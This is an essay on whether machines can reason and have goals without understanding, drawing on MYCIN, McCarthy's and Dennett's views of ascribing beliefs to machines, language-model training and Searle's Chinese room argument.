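# Whether machines can reason and pursue goals without understanding or insight

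## Reasoning, goals, understanding and insight: what the words mean

Some computer programs draw correct conclusions from facts and keep working towards an objective as circumstances change. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a program reasons, whether it has goals, and whether it could do both while understanding nothing about its subject. Most current arguments concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the disagreement predates them, and it is easier to see in an older program, because people wrote its rules by hand and anyone can read them.

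### MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to give expert-level advice in a narrow field. It advised physicians on which drugs to give a patient with a bacterial infection of the blood or, in later versions, meningitis. It grew out of the doctoral work of Edward Shortliffe, a medical student at Stanford University in the early 1970s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the project's own history, describes two main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds what specialists know, mostly as if-then rules, and the inference engine applies those rules to a case. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

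The program began each consultation with what its designers called the goal rule, which says roughly that if some organism in the patient requires treatment, the program should list the drugs that may work and pick the best. Shortliffe describes in *Details of the Consultation System* how the program applied this rule. It had to establish whether any organism required treatment, so it looked for rules that could settle that. One such rule covers organisms associated with significant disease. The program had no organisms on record yet, so it first asked the physician whether there were any. It then had to determine whether each one was significant. Another rule counts an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule yielded the site of the sample, so the program asked the physician for that too. Programmers call this procedure backward chaining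 because it starts with the desired conclusion and works back to the facts needed to reach it.

Naming the organism and choosing the drug worked in much the same way. Three of MYCIN's rules, in simplified form, make a short chain:

- If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow only without oxygen, there is evidence that it is *Bacteroides*.
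- If the organism is *Bacteroides*, choose among clindamycin (.99), chloramphenicol (.99), erythromycin (.57), tetracycline (.28) and carbenicillin (.27).
- If the patient has meningitis, exclude clindamycin, erythromycin and three other drugs.

For a meningitis patient whose sample fits the description, the chain leaves chloramphenicol at the head of the list.

The program also recorded uncertainty. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain), which the program's designers distinguished from a probability. If the organism grows *with* oxygen, for example, a different rule points to the family Enterobacteriaceae with a factor of .8. In Shortliffe's example, the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly certain (.8) and the growth with oxygen less so (.6). The program takes the lowest of these three numbers as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies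 it by the rule's factor, so it records the conclusion with a certainty of .6 × .8 = .48.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports a blinded comparison first published in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a program had produced some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's drugs covered the organism responsible in all ten cases, as did those prescribed by three of the five specialists.

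The result is respectable but easy to overstate. The best specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings behind the program, and each received 80 ratings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few. People had also examined the patients and written up the findings beforehand, and knowing what to write down is part of a doctor's skill. Still, on the task its designers set, the program did at least as well as the people who taught that task.

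### McCarthy's criticism

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had argued since 1958 that programs would need common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he described what happens if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and according to the World Health Organization, it can do so within hours. The essential treatment is to replace the fluid, with antibiotics added in severe cases.

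McCarthy traced the failure to the limited range of things MYCIN could hold information about. These included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. The program collected facts about the patient at hand but could not compare two patients, so it would have been hard to modify it to learn from experience. It also did not work out what a treatment would do. In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy points out that a doctor could not use MYCIN to find out what would happen if the patient got penicillin, or when the patient might go home. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about such effects, but the rules recorded only their conclusions.

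The cholera example is arguably unfair, because MYCIN's designers built it for blood infections and meningitis. McCarthy conceded most of this. He expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment, and he thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. But he complained that the program gave no sign when it had left the area where its advice was good. A programmer could fix the cholera case by adding a rule about fluids, but the next case outside the plan would need its own rule. McCarthy called programs with this weakness brittle.

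### What the case separates

MYCIN makes it possible to pull apart several things that usually come together in a human doctor.

Reasoning, in the broad sense, is drawing conclusions from facts, in steps where each conclusion rests on what came before. By that standard, MYCIN's chain from stain and shape to *Bacteroides* to chloramphenicol is reasoning. The standard does not require deduction, in which a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. Much everyday reasoning allows such cancellation, as in an example from McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning*. Someone who knows that a friend has a car concludes that the friend could offer a lift, drops the conclusion on hearing that the car is under repair, and takes it up again on hearing that it will be ready in half an hour. The definition leaves open whether a reasoner must understand the facts from which it draws conclusions. MYCIN matched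 the symbol for *Bacteroides* against other symbols, and some philosophers deny that anything in that process counts as drawing a conclusion, except to the people who read the output.

A goal is an outcome that a system works towards. An observer can check only whether the system's behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it changes with circumstances so as to keep bringing about the same outcome. MYCIN's behaviour was modestly goal-directed. Its questions depended on previous answers, it dropped a line of inquiry once a condition failed, and if the physician did not know the organism's identity, it tried to infer it from other findings. Its goal can hardly have been the patient's recovery, since the program could not represent recovery and did not estimate what its drugs would do. At most, its behaviour supports a goal like "end with a recommendation". The programmers chose the name "goal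 rule", so the name is not evidence of which outcome the program was working towards.

Understanding is grasping how facts are connected, so that one can explain them and handle new cases. When a physician typed WHY in reply to a question from MYCIN, the program showed the rules that had led to the question but could not explain the rules themselves. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he soon wrote an essay asking why one very simple rule, on tetracycline and young children, was so difficult to understand. The rule is not to give them the drug, because it can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this reason can judge that a dangerous infection matters more than stained teeth, but a program that has only the rule cannot. In *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), Clancey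 argued that MYCIN's links between findings and diagnoses condensed underlying models of disease, and that only those models could justify the links.

As part of the project, Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the assumption that rules good enough for giving advice would be good enough for teaching. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports strong evidence that the assumption was false, because tutoring needed more knowledge than advising. A set of rules could support sound prescriptions and still lack what a student needs to see why they are sound.

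Understanding also comes in degrees. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shallow from deep understanding of a sentence. Shallow understanding captures how the words fit together and how people use them. Deep understanding includes a mental model of the situation, with its people, objects and places, connected to what the listener knows about the world. Someone who reads that a man transferred wet glue from one piece of wood to another may take in only the words, or may also work out whether he scraped it off with a knife or pressed the pieces together. Casto and colleagues propose that the brain's language areas support only shallow understanding and pass information to other regions for the rest. One of their reasons is that these areas respond as strongly to well-formed nonsense as to plausible sentences. They present this as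 a hypothesis about brains that is still to be tested, but the distinction is also useful for machines, because it allows an answer other than yes or no to the question of whether they understand.

Cross-domain reasoning is using what one learned about one subject to solve a problem in another. A doctor who has never seen cholera but has seen people collapse from heat can apply the knowledge that loss of fluid kills to cholera. McCarthy thought that if-then rules were badly suited to this, because a rule ties a fact to one procedure. His example was the fact that colliding objects often make a noise, which people use to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one, or to predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on gravel. Each fact in MYCIN had only one use, but the Stanford group reused its inference engine in EMYCIN, a version without the medical rules, which they developed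 as a tool for building expert systems on other subjects. The method of drawing conclusions carried over quite well, but people had to supply new knowledge for each system.

Insight is seeing a problem in a new way that makes its solution available, as opposed to finding the solution by search or recall. A standard puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. One could try arrangements for a very long time, but the answer is clearly no once one notices that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour. MYCIN had no equivalent of that step, since it could describe a case only in the terms its designers had given it. Insight and understanding overlap but are not the same, since a student who would never have found the domino proof can still understand it after hearing it.

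### Performance, competence and a trap in the vocabulary

The 65% in the MYCIN evaluation measures performance, which is what a system is observed to do. Competence is the general ability that a test is meant to reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction familiar in the 1960s by separating a speaker's knowledge of a language from what the speaker says on a given occasion, including any slips. Performance can understate or overstate competence. A pupil with a fever may fail an examination in a subject she knows, while another may pass by memorising last year's answers. Ten good prescriptions for meningitis are evidence that MYCIN could prescribe for meningitis, but rather weak evidence that it could treat infections in general, as the cholera case shows. The competence that an investigator can infer from a score depends on which other explanations of the score have been ruled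 out, and researchers have designed experiments to rule them out.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses "competence" in nearly the opposite sense. In his phrase "competence without comprehension", it means only the ability to do a task, whatever produces that ability. MYCIN's good prescriptions were enough to make it competent in Dennett's sense, but they didn't establish whether it was competent in the psychologist's sense. Other writers use the word much as Dennett does. For instance, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, credits language models with "task competence" and treats agency as a separate matter. Below, "competence" has the psychologist's sense unless marked as Dennett's.

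### How language models and reasoning models are trained

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in stages, without anyone writing the model's rules.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of .5 and about 4.6 for a probability of .01. The procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The penalty has no term for truth, reasoning or goals, but predicting the last line of a proof or a detective story well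 might require something like following the argument, and much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

A pretrained network continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's judgements of which responses are better. Lin stresses that these later stages change the same weights that hold the network's knowledge, so they are not a removable filter on top. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and in an ordinary conversation the model learns only in the limited sense that earlier text affects what it produces next. It produces text one token at a time, choosing each token from the predicted probabilities, often with some randomness.

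Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers commonly use problems in areas such as mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the result. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the written steps must tend to help. However, individual steps may be invalid, and the steps may not accurately record how the network reached the answer.

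Developers can also connect a model to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions in its output and feeds the results back as new text. This system can pursue a goal through many steps and setbacks, even though each call to the model still yields only the next tokens. Lin thinks it is a mistake to infer from the training objective that the whole system is "just autocomplete", and equally a mistake to treat fluent text as evidence of beliefs or desires.

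### Four positions and four questions

Four positions dominate the debate. Dennett and his followers hold that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do. John Searle and his allies hold that handling symbols doesn't give a computer reasoning or goals, because the symbols mean something only to the people who use the computer. Others hold that reasoning depends on how a system produces its answers internally, so two systems that give identical answers may differ in whether they reason. Researchers who equate intelligence with generality judge a system by how well it handles problems that neither it nor its makers prepared for.

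These positions differ on four questions. Does a system reach right answers by using the right rule, or by using a shortcut that happens to give the same answers on the cases seen? Does what it learns in one domain carry over to another? Does a system that pursues a goal have that goal itself, or does the goal belong to the people who built and use the system? And can a machine have insight, or can it only search and recall?

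## The view that useful prediction is enough

Although McCarthy criticised MYCIN for its lack of common sense, he ascribed beliefs to much simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considers a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes nothing more, not even a belief about whether the heat is on. He also sees no need to say the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", since the sentence that states its belief belongs to our language and not to the device.

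McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to explain a thermostat, and that he ascribed them to one partly to provoke. His more serious examples are machines whose workings are hard to follow, such as a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If the system refuses to run a user's program, it may believe that the user has just had a turn, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs something unavailable. A technician can often test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the code. Even a technician who has the complete code usually can't observe the system's present state, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly to be useful.

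McCarthy called an ascription legitimate if it gives the same information about a machine that it would give about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. He also gave conditions for a good set of ascriptions. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as information comes in, and be fairly consistent. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. A smaller set of beliefs is better than a larger one if it accounts for the behaviour equally well. Without this last condition, one could say that a stone wants to stay where it is and believes it is succeeding.

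### Three ways to predict one chess move

Dennett reached similar conclusions independently. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of predicting that the computer will not take your knight because it would then lose its rook. To illustrate each stance with some invented details, suppose the computer can capture the knight at once, but after your reply and its next move, you will be able to capture the rook. A knight is usually valued at three pawns and a rook at five.

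From the physical stance, you would record the state of every component and use the laws of physics to trace the effects of your last move through the circuits until you reached the machine's reply. This would work in principle, but no one could finish the calculation in a lifetime.

From the design stance, you ignore the physics and follow the program. Suppose the program examines every sequence of four half-moves (two by each player), adds up the piece values at the end, and assumes that you will always choose the reply that is worst for it. Taking the knight gains 3 and then loses 5, a net −2. A quiet move elsewhere leaves the total at 0, so the program chooses that instead. This prediction is correct as long as the machine works as designed, whatever its parts are made of.

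From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player that wants to keep its pieces and knows where they all stand. You don't need to know its circuits or code. A rational player would see the threat to the rook, so you predict that the computer will leave the knight alone. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance.

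The intentional stance is convenient, but it assumes that the system is well designed for its goals, so it fails where the design is poor as well as where the machine breaks down. If the program looked only two half-moves ahead, it would take the knight, because its search would not reach the loss of the rook. You could keep the intentional description by saying that the computer did not know about the threat, but you would have learned this from its blunder or its code. If someone had spilled water into the machine, only the physical stance would help.

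In 1971 Dennett said that people could call the computer's beliefs "Intentional whatnots" if they preferred, since the predictions would be the same. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This stronger claim needs a further argument, because a description can be useful without being true.

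Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. He argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes of patterns in human affairs that absorb physical disturbances that might as well be random. An intentional description captures what would have stayed the same if the physical details had been different, which a list of the actual details leaves out, however accurate it is.

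### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract mathematical points that engineers nevertheless rely on. Some of his critics took the comparison to mean that beliefs are convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that only some abstract objects are useful. His example of a useless one is the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it plays no part in any good description of the world. He needed a general account of when a pattern is real.

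Dennett takes his definition of a pattern from the mathematics of data compression. According to him, a pattern exists in data if some description is shorter than the full list of the data, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. A series is random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. Suppose a rectangle of 900 dots has ten rows, each alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, like a bar code. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and sending "ten rows, alternating tens" takes far fewer. If some dots are then flipped at random, the sender can still transmit the rule plus a list of exceptions. A list of nine exceptions needs only about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to single out one dot in 900.

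If each dot has a probability *p* of being flipped, a standard formula from information theory gives the average length of the best code as −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits per dot, plus the short rule. For the whole picture, that comes to about 73 bits at 1% noise and about 730 at 25%, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot separately. At 50% it reaches 900, and there is no longer a pattern. A pattern can therefore be real even when it is quite noisy. This matters for beliefs because people often don't do what their beliefs and desires would lead one to expect.

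Dennett then turns to a system that changes over time, the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours: if exactly three are on, the cell will be on; if exactly two are on, it stays as it is; otherwise it goes off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid, yet some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across it, and one can in principle build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and similar pieces. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a self-copying machine that contains such a computer.

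Suppose that this vast arrangement is running a chess program. Someone could predict its future perfectly by applying Conway's rule to every cell, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. A second observer, who knows that it is playing chess, can work out White's best move and predict which stream of gliders will come next. This prediction could be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck it, but it takes vastly less computation. The second observer does not rely on hidden information, because both observers can see every cell.

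This is also his answer to the charge of fiction. If a person can bet on a pattern and keep winning, the pattern can hardly be an illusion. Astrologers also describe elaborate patterns in human lives, but Dennett remarks that people have grown rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. He calls his position a mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, holds that beliefs are real only if the brain contains sentence-like structures that correspond to them. Dennett thinks that many small processes can produce orderly behaviour without any of them containing a statement of the order, much as a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics without containing them.

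The argument is convincing that the pattern is real, but it is less clear that the pattern amounts to belief. A bar code is also a real pattern, and no one thinks it believes anything. Dennett further claims that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system that can be described efficiently by asking what a rational agent would do. Anyone who thinks the inner process matters will disagree. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its half of every conversation in a table, is meant to show why the process matters.

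### Competence without comprehension

If having beliefs and goals depends on how well that description predicts a system's behavior, a system can have them while understanding very little. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension." He defends the idea in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) and again in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) by comparing Darwin with Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer.

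Darwin's theory was that variation and selection could produce something as well made as an eye without any understanding. Before him, it seemed obvious that an eye required a maker who understood eyes. An early critic, Robert MacKenzie, thought the theory absurd because it meant that one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts this as an excellent summary of the theory. In the 1930s, when a "computer" was usually a person hired partly for knowing arithmetic, Turing similarly showed that a device which reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table can carry out any calculation that a person can do by rule, without knowing what a number is. Dennett holds that abilities come first and that enough of them, suitably combined, eventually make up comprehension, whereas people had assumed in both cases that comprehension must come first and produce the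 ability.

Dennett offers human beings as proof that uncomprehending parts can produce comprehension. In a passage quoted by List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, he describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism", with no extra ingredient. People comprehend things, though their cells don't. This is a good reply to the argument that a machine can't understand because none of its parts do, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has its parts arranged in the right way.

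Dennett also does not expect a line where comprehension begins. He sorts creatures by how they come to do the right thing. The simplest follow routines that evolution has fixed. Others also learn from reward and punishment. More capable ones can test an action on an inner model of the world, so that a bad idea fails before it does harm. Human beings also use tools for thinking that they did not invent for themselves, such as words, arithmetic and maps. Each addition lets a creature cope with more new situations, and Dennett thinks having more comprehension consists in being able to do this.

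Dennett's best-known example of behaviour with very little comprehension is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which he describes in *Elbow Room* (1984) using an account by the science writer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In Wooldridge's account, this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Her check therefore seems to be a routine that starts over whenever the cricket is out of place, rather than the intelligent precaution it resembles.

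Real wasps behave less uniformly than the anecdote suggests. In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer traces it to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879, and argues that the evidence was equivocal from the start. Fabre himself found wasps in another colony that gave up the routine after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket directly inside. The story is therefore poor evidence that insects are automata. It still illustrates the value of interrupting the wasp, because watching her undisturbed could not have shown how flexible she was. The wasps that changed their routine also fit rather well with the idea that comprehension comes in degrees.

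On this view, a machine can reason and pursue goals with very little understanding, and it differs from a person only in degree. MYCIN had beliefs about infections and a modest goal, and it used those beliefs to draw conclusions that served the goal. It comprehended little because so few situations were open to it. McCarthy made a similar point about the chess programs of the 1970s, which he thought Dennett had credited with rather too much. He thought they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and he blamed many of their weaknesses on this.

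### Does this make minds too cheap?

Many people's first reaction is that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be wrong. Searle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called McCarthy's claim that they do his all-time favourite in the literature of exaggerated claims for computers. Dennett invites the same objection by applying the intentional stance to clams and to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He even applies it to lightning, which, an electrician told him, wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into a worse one.

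One reply is that the intentional stance must be compared with other ways of describing the same system. Stephen Stich, a critic of Dennett, quotes Dennett's description of intentional systems in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) as those whose behaviour the stance predicts "most efficiently". A thermostat hardly qualifies, because "It switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21" is short, easy to use and more exact than any talk of belief. No comparably simple rule exists for the chess computer.

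Jonathan Bennett suggests a related test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He would allow talk of thoughts and wants only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, and he thinks this would have saved Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". The test could be applied to Dennett's example of a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and goes to the cheese. On other days the mouse might avoid the cat by freezing, taking a longer route or staying in its nest. These movements have little in common physically, but they all make sense for an animal that wants to avoid a cat. A thermostat's switchings already have the temperature at the sensor in common, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing.

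McCarthy answered that although a single thermostat may be easy to describe in physical terms, thermostats measure and record temperature in many different ways, and the three beliefs stay more constant across them than the mechanisms do. That is true, but "a device that keeps the temperature within a range" covers the same devices and is a description from the design stance. If a line is needed, Bennett's test seems a better place to draw it.

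Dennett is not sure that a thermostat has beliefs. Later in *True Believers*, he points out that a simple thermostat's states could as easily control the water in a tank as the heat in a room, so little ties them to temperature. As the device gains more ways of sensing and heating the room, it would work in fewer other environments. Its states gradually come to be about the room, and he sees no point in the process at which real belief appears. On this reply, the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale, so it isn't a counterexample to his view.

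Another version of the worry is that observers ascribe minds very readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers saw moving triangles and circles as characters who chased and feared one another. It also describes ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used superficial tricks of language but still gave some users the impression that it understood them. But the intentional stance, properly used, requires successful prediction, and the temptation to ascribe a mind isn't enough. Anyone who expected ELIZA to remember a problem and give relevant advice would soon have been disappointed.

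Language models make this defence harder to apply, because they meet such expectations more often. Freire and colleagues warn that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. List follows Dennett closely but expects many people to find Dennett's account too dependent on the interpreter. He asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. This test is stricter, because a description can predict what a system will do but explain poorly why it does it.

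### When two interpretations fit equally well

A second objection is that the same behaviour may fit several sets of beliefs and goals, leaving it unclear which the system really has. McCarthy expected this to be rare in practice, and compared finding a machine's beliefs to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers never prove that a solution is the only one, but they almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. He added that if behaviour were that ambiguous, we would constantly have doubts about our acquaintances' beliefs that we couldn't resolve.

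By that standard, a thermostat is a very short message. McCarthy himself noted that its three beliefs could be replaced with two others, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be, and he could not say which version was better. Richer behaviour helps, but only if someone looks at cases where the competing descriptions lead to different predictions. For the chess program, "it wants to win" and "it wants to keep more pieces than its opponent" lead to the same prediction about the knight, and about most other moves. The predictions differ when giving up the queen would force checkmate ten moves later, too far ahead for the program to calculate. The program will keep the queen, and anyone who says "it wants to win" then has to add that it didn't know about the checkmate. Researchers have devised tests of this kind for whether a system has a particular goal.

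Dennett accepts that two interpretations might remain tied on every test, although a summary of his view quoted by the blog New Savanna (2015) calls such ties most improbable. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who both predict a woman called Ella's behaviour well over many years but treat different parts of it as noise. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett argues, this need not show that Brown had the better account, since Jones may have been right just as often in their other disagreements. Some interpretations are plainly wrong, because their defenders have to invent ever stranger stories to save them. But when two interpretations are both good, there may be no further fact about what Ella really believed.

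Dennett considers the obvious objection that a close look at Ella's last moments would have favoured Brown. He grants that it would, but says that looking so closely means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and neither interpreter claimed to predict at that level of detail. His position is consistent but hard to accept, because most people would say that Ella either intended to die or did not, however well two outsiders could predict her behaviour from opposite assumptions.

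## The view that handling symbols yields neither reasoning nor goals

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that whether something has beliefs cannot depend on whether an observer finds it useful to say so, because otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He started from the premise that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and he counted any theory that denies this as refuted.

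Searle's position depends on a distinction between original and derived meaning. A shopping list has derived meaning, since it is about eggs only because someone uses it to remember eggs. The shopper's thought that there are no eggs left is about eggs without anyone having to interpret it, so its meaning is original. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, which is broader than intending to do something. He held that computers have no intentionality of their own, and that any they seem to have belongs to their programmers and users.

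MYCIN shows why this is plausible. Suppose someone replaces "gram-negative" throughout the program with A1, "rod-shaped" with A2, *Bacteroides* with B1 and chloramphenicol with C1. The program will run exactly as before and recommend C1. Someone else could then write a key that makes the same rules diagnose faults in car engines, with C1 standing for a new battery. Nothing in the program makes it about infections rather than engines. If reasoning is drawing conclusions from facts, MYCIN has no facts to draw them from, only marks that physicians read as stating facts. It has no goal either, because a goal has to be about something, such as curing a patient, and its marks refer to a patient only for the people who use it. On this view, MYCIN doesn't reason, even narrowly or badly, any more than a slide rule does, although people can reason with its help.

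### The Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

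Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories equally well. In English he draws inferences from what the story says, whereas in Chinese he knows only which symbols follow which. He does everything that the computer does without knowing that the story is about a hamburger.

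Searle later turned this into an argument with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols according to their shapes, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. People's thoughts are about things.
3. Operating on symbols according to their shapes is not the same as having contents, and is not enough to produce them.

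Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself to give something a mind. Few people dispute the second premise. The room example is meant to support the third, which he calls a simple logical truth in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* That seems too strong. It may be a logical truth that shape and meaning are different, but one thing can produce another quite different from it, so the claim that shapes are not enough for meaning still needs the example.

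The conclusion is also narrower than many people assume. Searle thought it obvious that a machine can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that an artificial machine might think too, if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. But he denied that the right program would be enough regardless of what it ran on. The same program could run on a system of water pipes, and he thought it absurd that pipes could understand Chinese. He also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched.

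Some critics dispute the first premise, arguing that a running program is more than a set of formal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are formal, nothing formal is sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. A written recipe does nothing by itself, but following it sets off physical processes, and so does running a program. Searle could reply that the crumbliness comes from the flour and the heat, and that someone who followed the recipe with sand would not get a cake. The question is then whether understanding is like crumbliness, which needs the right ingredients, or like addition, which any suitably organised mechanism can do. Searle questioned even the addition case. In a passage reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, he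 also claims that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that a machine's voltages count as symbols only because someone treats them as symbols.

A language model has no rule book about restaurants, but if Searle's argument works against Schank's programs, it works against language models as well. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought that networks organised more like brains were a different matter. However, a person could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand without knowing what the numbers stood for. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, so at one operation per second the man in the room would need more than 6,000 years for each token. Dennett thought that a system this slow could not be intelligent, because intelligence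 requires responding to the world in time. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that slowness has nothing to do with whether one understands.

### Could something other than the man understand?

The most common objection is the systems reply, which holds that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. On this view, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and needn't understand Chinese himself, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

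The inference from "Searle doesn't understand Chinese" to "nothing in the room does" is doubtful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Jack Copeland objected that parts of a person can do things that the person can't. Something in a cricketer's brain solves the equations needed to catch a ball, though the cricketer may be unable to solve them. David Cole suggested asking the room personal questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it must be someone other than Searle, created by the running program, and Searle's failure to understand them is no evidence about that other mind. The same program might also answer in Korean as a third person, with different memories and no knowledge of Chinese.

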